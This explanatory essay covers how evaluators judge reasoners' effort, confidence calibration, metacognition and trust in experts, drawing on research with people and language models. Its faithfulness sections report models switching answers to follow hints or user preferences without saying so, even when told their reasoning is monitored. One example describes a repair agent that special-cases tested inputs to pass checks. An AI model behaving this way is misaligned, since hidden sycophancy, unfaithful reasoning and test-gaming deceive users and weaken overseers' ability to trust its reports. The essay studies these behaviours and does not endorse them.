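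Spending longer on hard items may achieve very little. In 1988 Nelson and Leonesio asked some learners to emphasise accuracy and others speed. Those aiming for accuracy spent up to ten seconds more on each item, and gave most of the extra time to the difficult ones, but remembered hardly any more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect". Their data couldn't show whether the learners would have done better by spending the time on other items.

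Whether they would have depends on how much each item benefits from more study. Suppose another ten seconds would raise the chance of remembering a hard word from 10% to 12%, and of remembering a moderately hard word from 50% to 65%. If both words are worth the same, the moderately hard one is the better choice, even though the learner knows it better already. In general, if $p_i(t_i)$ is the chance of remembering item $i$ after studying it for time $t_i$, $w_i$ is what remembering it is worth, and extra study brings smaller and smaller gains, the learner does best when

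$$w_i\, p_i'(t_i) = c$$

for every item studied, where $c$ is the value of a little more time spent on something else. Difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on how fast the person learns.

Learners seem to take some account of their time and goals when choosing what to study. Son and Metcalfe (2000) found that people short of time concentrated on easier material. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, notes that people also turn to easier items when they need to remember only a few, and that favouring hard items makes sense if the aim is to know everything equally well. Kornell and Bjork (2007) report that learners with no chance of mastering everything chose the easiest of the items they hadn't learned yet. Other researchers have found that people spend longest on items they are moderately confident of remembering, and less on those that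 seem very easy or very hard.

An evaluator can judge whether a learner divided study time well by comparing the result with that of another division of the same total. *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning* did this with lists of words. People who controlled their own study time later recognised more words than people who had the same total time but no control over it. They also did better than a group whose time the experimenters divided according to how hard the words usually are. But only the learners who gave more time to the hard words benefited from having control. Extra work on hard items was therefore useful in this experiment, though it had achieved little in Nelson and Leonesio's. An evaluator can't tell whether a student's struggle with the hardest page is wasted effort without knowing how much the student is learning from it.

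### Is good attention a virtue?

Some philosophers argue that attending to the right things is part of thinking well, not just a way to get more answers right. In *Attunement* (2022), Georgi Gardiner argues that habits of attention can be intellectual virtues or vices. Disproportionate attention can mislead people even when everything they believe is true and well supported. For example, someone who constantly reads about plane crashes might have accurate beliefs about each one but still think about flying in a distorted way.

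A critic could reply that the fault lies in some further belief, perhaps that flying is more dangerous than it is, and that attention matters only because it affects what people believe. But the reader might give the correct accident rate when asked and still think first of crashes whenever someone mentions a trip. If that is an intellectual fault, a test of the reader's beliefs won't reveal it.

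In her 2013 work on selection effects, Susanna Siegel argued that what a person attends to can produce a kind of confirmation bias in perception, and so affect how well their experiences support their beliefs. For example, an interviewer who dislikes a candidate may notice only the weak answers. Each observation may be accurate, but together they support the interviewer's low opinion less well than they seem to.

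An outsider could test for this by showing the interviewer the same written answers under different names. If the interviewer spends longer on the weak answers, and remembers more of them, when they dislike the supposed candidate, their dislike is probably affecting what they pay attention to. The outsider doesn't need to know exactly how much attention each answer deserves, only that the name should make no difference.

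Other faults are harder to observe. Sebastian Watzl describes attention as a matter of priority, in which some parts of a person's mental life are central and others peripheral. Priorities often affect what people look at, ask about and remember, but someone can dwell on a worry with their eyes closed. Even with a perfect record, an evaluator can't tell that the person's priorities were wrong without some standard of what deserves attention. The payoffs and probabilities supplied that standard in the gambling experiments, but people disagree about it in ordinary life.

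### Does longer reasoning mean more effort?

Reasoning models write out their working, which seems to be an unusually convenient record of effort because an evaluator can count the words. If a model manages its effort well, we might expect it to write more when a question needs more thought.

Models sometimes write more when a problem is harder. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. But in *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a much looser connection. They trained models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, so they knew exactly how many steps each maze needed. The models often wrote far too much, even for mazes with no walls. Length matched difficulty mainly when the mazes resembled those in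 training, which suggests that the models were partly recalling how long such solutions usually are. In the disputed Tower of Hanoi experiments, models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked at the method as well as the length. They gave models a list of trials in which 3 to 16 variables were each on or off. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known rule, and the model had to find the pair. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, which requires little memory. Or it could go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit, which requires remembering all the remaining pairs.

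With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. With more variables, they increasingly switched to elimination, although Hu and colleagues say that nobody had explicitly trained them to save computation. Another language model classified the methods, and was right on 86% of the examples the researchers had labelled by hand. The models also wrote more as the number of variables or trials increased. The researchers conclude that models can learn to use their resources rationally without being rewarded for it.

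The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than Hu and colleagues suggest. For example, the models used elimination less when the rule was "exclusive or", where the outcome is on if exactly one of the two variables is on. Hu and colleagues consider this economical because they think such trials rule out fewer pairs. But if each variable is on half the time, a wrong pair that shares no variable with the right one fits a random "exclusive or" trial 50% of the time. When the rule is "and", where both variables must be on, such a pair fits (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 62.5% of the time. On average, elimination therefore shortens the list faster with "exclusive or". The models may have used it less for some other reason, such as difficulty in applying the rule.

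The length of a model's reasoning is even harder to interpret. A model that followed a fixed procedure would also write more when there were more variables and trials to check, without adjusting its effort. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning may reflect a limited ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort. In that case, the model writes those results down because it would otherwise lose them.

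Training can also make reasoning longer for reasons unrelated to the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) points out that a common training formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token for a 1,000-token answer, but only 0.00025 per token for a 4,000-token one. The formula therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so models can learn to write more when they are wrong.

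An evaluator can test whether length reflects managed effort by varying the reward for the same question, as in the experiments with red and blue balls, or by varying the penalty for each word. If the model writes more when the reward is higher, the size of the task can't explain the difference. The evaluator should also check that the extra writing improves accuracy, since the model might have learned to write more whenever a question sounds important.

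### From actions to a policy

An AI agent also leaves a record of its actions, such as the files it opens and the changes it makes. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) propose using this record to infer the agent's policy, and compare the approach to process tracing in people.

In one of their examples, two agents repair a faulty program. The first adds special instructions for the cases that the tests check, while the second finds and fixes the general fault. Both programs pass all the tests, but only the second is likely to work on new cases. An evaluator could often tell the agents apart from the size and structure of their edits.

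Cherep and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the property that the evaluator cares about, such as its strategy. If two policies have the same score but differ in that property, the score alone can't identify it. The evaluator then needs another measure, $B$, drawn from the record of actions, such that

$$\phi(\pi_A) \ne \phi(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_A) \ne B(\pi_B).$$

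This requirement is weaker than it looks, because the complete record of actions satisfies it automatically if policies that differ in strategy always lead to different actions. The evaluator still has to work out which differences in the record reflect strategy and which are incidental. Cherep and colleagues note that people can interpret such records, but that this is slow and subjective, and they call for automated methods.

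A finite record of behaviour, like Ada's single exam paper, can't separate policies that differ only in situations the agent hasn't met. Cherep and colleagues therefore recommend changing the agent's surroundings in controlled ways. Suppose a shopping agent recommends a highly rated coat that suits the customer. It may have considered the customer's preferences, or just picked the highest rating. The evaluator can lower that coat's rating, raise the rating of one the customer would dislike, and see which the agent recommends.

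## What do a reasoner's claims about its own answers and thinking show?

An evaluator could also ask the shopping agent how sure it is that the customer will like the coat, and why it recommended that one. The evaluator can check the agent's confidence against how its recommendations turn out. The agent's reasons are harder to check, because they concern a process the evaluator can't see.

Both kinds of claim are relevant to resource management. A student who can tell which of her answers are unreliable knows which ones to go back to, and if she knows why she got stuck, she can try another method.

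### Right 70% of the time

A reasoner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A reasoner that is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, someone who says "100%" after every right answer and "99%" after every wrong one. This person's confidence separates the answers perfectly but is far too high for the wrong ones.

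The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is sensitive to both qualities. It is the average squared gap between confidence and result:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The reasoner who always says "70%" scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

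In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. We group the answers by stated confidence, with $n_k$ answers at confidence $f_k$, of which a share $\bar o_k$ are right. If $\bar o$ is the share of all answers that are right, then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

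Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for all three reasoners below, who are each right 70% of the time.

| What the reasoner says | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest, and is right that often | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
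| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.294 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.294 |

The reasoner with the worst score gives the most useful information. Anyone who has noticed that its "99%" means "wrong" can always tell which answers to trust. An outsider can correct poor calibration in this way, but if a reasoner always says "70%", relabelling can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes a similar criticism of expected calibration error, a common score for language models that averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that always says "90%" and is right 90% of the time gets a perfect score.

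The Brier score also gives a reasoner a reason to be honest, but only if the reasoner cares about its score. If it believes its chance of being right is $p$ and states $f$, it expects a score of $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$, which is lowest when $f = p$. A reasoner that thinks the chance is 70% but says "90%" expects 0.25 instead of 0.21.

Checking calibration requires many answers at each confidence level. Even a perfectly calibrated reasoner who gives 50 answers at 80% confidence will usually get between 69% and 91% of them right.

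### Correcting for easy questions

It is easier to notice our own mistakes on an easy task than on a hard one, so someone may seem to have more insight just because the questions were easier. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory. One of Servajean and Servajean's tasks makes a convenient example. Somebody has removed the word "the" from half of a set of sentences, and the reasoner has to say which ones are altered. The theory treats each sentence as giving the reasoner a certain amount of evidence, which tends to be higher for altered sentences. The evidence for each kind of sentence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between the centres of the two curves is

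$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of altered sentences that the reasoner calls altered, $F$ is the share of intact ones that it calls altered, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Suppose the reasoner says "altered" when the evidence is above the midpoint between the curves, and feels sure when the evidence is more than one unit from the midpoint.

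| $d'$ | Accuracy | Feels sure when right | Feels sure when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% |

When a reasoner follows the same rule on two tasks and bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answers, its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones much better on the easier task. An evaluator has to allow for the difference in difficulty before comparing two reasoners.

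Maniscalco and Lau proposed a way to do so in 2012. Their measure, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce the reasoner's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the reasoner's real $d'$ gives the M-ratio. For example, a reasoner might have a $d'$ of 2 but feel sure of only 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 would produce those figures, so meta-$d'$ is 1 and the M-ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. The ratio can exceed 1 if the reasoner learns more between answering and rating.

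### How good are the measures?

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six datasets from people who chose between two options in perceptual tasks and rated their confidence. To test the measures' validity, he made the ratings slightly less informative by lowering a few on right answers and raising a few on wrong ones. All 17 scores fell. When he altered 2% of the ratings in one dataset, the average meta-*d*′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98.

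The uncorrected measures, including meta-*d*′, rose steeply when the task became easier. The M-ratio, which divides meta-*d*′ by *d*′, removed most of this effect, though it tended to be slightly lower on easier tasks. Subtracting *d*′ instead overcorrected more. The M-ratio also rose somewhat when people gave higher confidence ratings in general, so more confident people can appear to have slightly more insight than they do.

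With 100 answers, scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers had correlations above 0.83 for every measure. With 50 answers, the average correlation was only 0.42. Scores agreed much less well between days. Among 70 people tested on six days, the reliability of the M-ratio was 0.42 even with 400 answers, although that of average confidence was above 0.86. People's general confidence therefore seems to be a stable trait, but an M-ratio from one day is weak evidence of a stable competence. Only one data set was suitable for comparing days. The M-ratio's reliability may also be low partly because the people tested had similar M-ratios, since people who are nearly the same can't be ranked consistently even with a precise measure.

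Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, with at least 100 answers per person, or 400 for comparing people. He also recommends using questions of a single difficulty, because mixing difficulties can inflate the score. Someone evaluating how a reasoner manages its resources may still want a mixture, since knowing which questions are hard helps the reasoner decide where to spend time. But a reasoner could be good at telling hard questions from easy ones and still be poor at noticing its own mistakes on questions of equal difficulty.

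### How sure are language models?

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratios of three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models looked for missing words, judged whether phrases were positive or negative, and judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The positive-or-negative task used 20,000 phrases, and the other two used 10,000 sentences each. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were informative but less so than they could have been.

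A popular uncorrected measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. By this measure, DeepSeek showed more insight into its judgements of positive and negative phrases than Mistral did into its judgements of speech and writing. The M-ratio corrects for how easy each task is for the model, and it reversed the order because DeepSeek's task was easier.

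Questions with open answers, such as "Who wrote *Emma*?", have no $d'$, because the reasoner isn't choosing between two alternatives. Cacioli used a measure from information theory instead:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

$H$ is our uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we learn the reasoner's confidence, and $I$ is how much that uncertainty falls once we learn it. Cacioli gave each of four small models 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings for how randomly they choose words, for 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli inferred a model's confidence from the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer, rather than having the model state it.

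On the larger of the two question sets, this confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty. The most accurate model, which was right 63% of the time, had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate, at 48%, had the most informative. On the other set, accuracy and informativeness were unrelated. Cacioli had earlier reported a perfect inverse relationship between them, but it disappeared after a correction to the marking. The original marking program had rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers. Such errors make a model look overconfident as well as less accurate, because the program marks some of its confident right answers wrong.

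*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words or numbers. It also reports that stated confidence and word probabilities measure different things, so a finding about a model's confidence applies only to the method used to measure it. The results surveyed in *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) are mixed. Cash and colleagues found that models were largely overconfident on several tasks and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Pavlovic and colleagues found models underconfident on a coaching task. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved models' answers but worsened their assessments of those answers.

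According to the survey, models cannot work out how best to divide limited effort among several problems, including when to persist and when to move on. Liu and colleagues say there has been little work on this, so the finding is provisional, but it suggests that a model could give informative confidence ratings and still fail to use them in deciding what to work on.

### Leaving a question blank

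Abstention shows whether a reasoner acts on its doubts. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and a blank earns nothing. A reasoner whose chance of being right is $p$ gains on average by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and a blank scores zero, the reasoner should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The reasoner in the table who was 90% sure on half the questions and 50% sure on the rest would lose an average of 0.2 points per question by answering them all. If it answered only the half it was surer of, it would gain an average of 0.3 points across all the questions. The reasoner who always says "70%" cannot pick out the questions it is more likely to get right, so its best option is to leave every question blank.

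Cacioli ranked four models by how informative their confidence was, and by how much their accuracy rose when their least confident answers were discarded. The two rankings matched exactly. With only four models, that would happen by chance one time in 24, and Cacioli calculated both rankings from the same answers, so they were likely to agree to some extent.

A reasoner can look prudent by abstaining too often. Suppose one student answers 10 of 100 questions and gets them all right, while another answers 80 and gets 72 right. The cautious student is right on 100% of the questions answered, and the bolder one on 90%. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the cautious student scores 10 and the bolder one scores 72 − 24 = 48. The cautious student does better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7.75 points. An evaluator should therefore report both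 how many questions a reasoner answered and how many it got right, and should announce the penalty beforehand.

The evaluator can also ask the student for her best guess on the questions she left blank, with no penalty for wrong answers. If the cautious student gets 80% of them right, she should have answered many of them when the threshold was 75%. If she gets 30% right, leaving them blank was sensible. The evaluator also has to make sure that she skipped them because she was unsure and not because she was short of time, since a student may skip a question that she knows she could solve in twenty minutes.

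Cautious language is much weaker evidence than a blank answer, because a reasoner loses nothing by using it. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) points out that a model can say "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated. An evaluator can test whether a reasoner's caution responds to what is at stake. Servajean and Servajean told their three models that one of the two possible answers was risky, and the models usually became more reluctant to give it. GPT-5 did so on every task. For a reasoner with a $d'$ of 2 and no initial bias, a shift at least as large as GPT-5's would reduce false reports of a missing word from 16% to about 5%, but would also reduce correct reports from 84% to about 66%. The models couldn't abstain in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether they would leave the right questions blank.

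### Why people think they did it

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, and sometimes noticed it without realising that it had influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

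Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what is likely to cause what. A shopper assumes that people choose stockings for their quality, so she says she did too. Such explanations can be right, but only when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. An outsider with the same theories could often give the same explanation, so an accurate report doesn't prove that the person looked inward.

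In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

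If someone is handed the photograph of a face they rejected and praises its earrings, they can't be reporting why they chose the other face. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when the photographs aren't swapped. But the explanations people gave after a swap were about as confident and detailed as the others, so an evaluator couldn't have told them apart by how convincing they were.

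In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can reliably report information they are attending to while they do a task, but that their reports become unreliable when a question requires them to infer something they never attended to. Someone doing 37 × 4 in their head can say "twenty-eight, carry two" as they go, because those numbers are in their short-term memory. If we ask them afterwards why they started with the units, they may have to guess.

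On this view, asking the stocking shoppers for their reasons invited a guess, because they may never have thought about the position of the stockings. An evaluator should therefore ask a reasoner to think aloud during a task, saying what it is considering but not explaining why. In later experiments, people who described their thoughts only after finishing forgot or made up a good deal on every task. But thinking aloud can change how people do a task, so an evaluator should compare the results of people who think aloud with those of people who work in silence.

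Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and a reanalysis of one of the studies found that participants did have some access to their reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far.

### Do models mention the hint?

Reasoning models write out their working, which resembles thinking aloud. Researchers have tested whether this working is faithful, meaning that it names whatever influenced the answer, with a method much like Nisbett and Wilson's. They give a model a question, then give it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its working mentions the hint.

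In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and describes a similar test of 12 downloadable models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for a claim that the model had given that answer before.

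These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The 70% figure comes from a language model that judged whether the working relied on the hint. When Young first searched for words such as "professor" and had other models judge only the remaining cases, the overall rate was 83%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 54% to 97%. A model can mention the professor, say it will work the problem out independently, and still give the professor's answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's main analysis, nearly twice its rate in the earlier test, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.

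Some explanations that don't mention the hint may also be accurate, because the hint didn't affect the answer. Models can change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes, and the new answer will sometimes happen to be the one the hint suggested. If 20 answers in 100 switch to the suggested option when a hint is added, but two of them would have switched with any extra sentence, then a tenth of the apparent cases of influence were not caused by what the hint said. An evaluator could measure this by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the hint.

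People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than people who also see its working. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found that the models referred to the hint in their working about 87% of the time, but in their final answers only 29% of the time. One model referred to it 93% of the time in its working and never in its final answers.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. The working counted as faithful only if the model wrote that it was going to fit its answer to the user's preference. If a share $C$ of answers follow the preference, and a share $V$ of those come with such a statement, then the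 share that follow it silently is

$$C\,(1-V).$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those come with a statement, 20% of all answers follow it silently.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference reached them through a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from sources such as old emails than when they read a summary of it. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning hardly changed the difference between tools and messages. Overall, answers matched the user's preference about half the time, but an answer can match without the preference influencing it, so the rates of silent matching probably include some honest answers.

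The effect of a plain summary fits Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people report a cause more accurately when it is noticeable. This doesn't mean models and people leave causes out for the same reason.

### Does the working do any work?

A model can mention every influence on its answer and still write out reasoning that plays no part in producing that answer. We can test for this by altering the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a great deal from task to task. If a model gives the same answer whatever mistakes we insert, it probably isn't relying on the steps we changed.

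*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines this idea with hints. In 100 examples, the researchers compared how many steps of a model's reasoning affected its answer with and without a hint. The hint sharply reduced the number, both in the 58 cases where the model switched to the suggested answer and in the 37 where it would have given that answer anyway. A reader could easily have missed the change in those 37 cases, because the answer stayed the same. In the five cases where the model resisted the hint, the number hardly changed, though five cases are too few to prove much.

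*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as those written for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. This makes it doubtful that the other models' reasoning decided their answers, but similarity measures can be crude. Two proofs may reach opposite conclusions because they differ by a single "not".

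Developers can train models to be more forthcoming. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method intended to make reasoning more faithful. In its examples, the model trained this way named the hint, while models trained in other ways justified the same wrong answer without mentioning it. The examples are encouraging, but a model might learn to mention every hint, including those it ignored. An evaluator should check that the model mentions hints more often when they change its answer than when they don't.

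Some models seem able to describe how they decide. In a study reported by Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer asked models how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 described its weights about as well as people describe theirs, while the older GPT-4o did not. An evaluator can check such a claim from behaviour alone. If a reasoner says it cares twice as much about a flat's price as about its size, the evaluator can vary both and see whether its choices match those weights.

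### What explanations are good for

An explanation can be valuable even if it doesn't describe how the reasoner reached the answer. If a mathematician guesses a theorem in a dream and later proves it, the proof isn't a record of the dream, but it still shows that the theorem is true and that the mathematician, or whoever helped, can construct a proof. This applies only to explanations that we can check step by step. A doctor's remark that a patient "just looked ill" may be a truthful report, but it gives us little to check.

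A model's explanation can also include an admission that it took a shortcut. If it writes that it will give the answer in the grading key because the key says so, we learn that it noticed the key, and we have a reason to distrust its answer. We learn less if it doesn't mention the key, since models often leave out hints that influenced them. An evaluator therefore shouldn't conclude from the lack of an admission that the model took no shortcut.

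A reasoner's explanations help us judge how it manages its resources mainly by giving us predictions to test. Suppose Ada says that she checks how many points each exam question is worth before deciding where to start. She may be remembering what she did or describing what a sensible student would do. Moving the valuable question around the paper, as before, would help show whether the claim is true of her. If it is, she has predicted her own behaviour correctly, even if she worked it out by watching herself as an outsider would.

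## How can someone who does not know the right answers judge a reasoner?

An evaluator can check Ada's account of her exam strategy by watching where she starts. But to check her answers, the evaluator has to know which ones are right, and often nobody available does. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed can't grade their answers or check their calibration, because both require knowing when each engineer was right.

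### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that she trusts enough to use. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. The danger is circularity, because she may need the expertise she lacks to use this evidence.

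To accept a conclusion because of the argument for it, a novice has to know whether the premises are true and how strongly they support the conclusion, which may require the expertise she lacks. Goldman suggests that she can instead infer indirectly, from how the debate goes, which expert knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. This only partly solves the problem, because it can take expertise to tell a real rebuttal from a confident change of subject. Goldman also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

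A credential's value as evidence depends on the experts who grant it. An institution certifies students who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that its authorities consider fundamental. A diploma in astrology, for example, shows that astrologers approve of the holder, but a novice still has to ask whether astrology's claims are true.

Outsiders can more easily check whether an expert has something to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap is a good reason for suspicion, although the companies may also have funded studies of more promising drugs. An expert with nothing to gain may still be ignorant, and a whole field can share a bias that no outsider notices.

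### Questions that become checkable

Goldman argues that a novice can use someone's track record, even though counting past successes requires knowing the right answers, because a question can be beyond her at one time and easy for her later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can tell, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something she doesn't. In the same way, a car owner who can't diagnose the engine can tell whether it starts after the repair.

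An expert's track record is especially strong evidence because a novice can use it without trusting any other expert. It can also strengthen weaker evidence, such as credentials. Once a few experts have established good records, the novice has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

A reasoner's good record is evidence of skill only if it beats what an ignorant person could achieve. Someone who knows no astronomy can predict every day that there will be no eclipse tomorrow and almost always be right. Goldman points out that many expert questions, such as which of thousands of medicines will help a patient, have a huge number of possible answers, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Even then, the novice needs to compare treated patients with untreated ones, since many people recover without treatment.

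Track records are often unavailable, as Goldman admits about jurors. They may also cover the wrong questions. An economist who predicts next month's inflation well may be poor at predicting what a tax will do over twenty years, and nobody can check the second prediction in time. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem because attempts to solve it won't reliably make judgements better justified. The argument is persuasive for a juror who has only credentials and manner to go on, but much less so for the astronomer.

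### How much does a second expert add?

Suppose another engineer agrees with the first. Goldman uses probability theory to show how much this should matter. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two experts' each asserting it. Their combined evidence favours $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X, Y\mid H)}{P(X, Y\mid \text{not }H)} = \frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not }H)}.$$

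The last fraction is the weight of evidence that the second expert adds. If each expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, one assertion of $H$ favours it by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and two independent assertions favour it by 16 to 1. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, the last fraction is 1 and the evidence stays at 4 to 1. For the same reason, a thousand followers who blindly repeat a guru add no evidence to the guru's own assertion.

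The second expert can learn from the first and still add evidence, as long as she would be less likely to agree with him if he were wrong. If she checks his reasoning and endorses 95% of his true claims but only 60% of his false ones, the last fraction is about 1.6, and their agreement favours $H$ by about 6 to 1.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent of each other once we account for the truth. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. He concludes that a smaller group of experts can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

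### Judging the same case twice

A novice who can't wait for a track record can show an expert the same case twice. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. They combined the two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

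A reasoner can easily be consistent, or give different cases different ratings, if it doesn't have to do both. A doctor who calls every patient "medium risk" is perfectly consistent, and one who picks ratings at random gives different patients different ratings.

Weiss and Shanteau did not specify how to measure the two quantities. One way is to divide the variance of a judge's average ratings for different cases by the average variance of the judge's repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose three doctors each rate the risks of three patients twice on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true risks are 20, 50 and 80.

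| Doctor | True risk 20 | True risk 50 | True risk 80 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |
| Erratic | 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 70, 90 | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Mistaken | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |

The mistaken doctor has the scale backwards but scores as well as the accurate one, because replacing every rating $r$ with $100 - r$ changes neither variance. The erratic doctor, whose average ratings are exactly right, scores 25 times lower. A doctor who rated patients by their height could also score very well.

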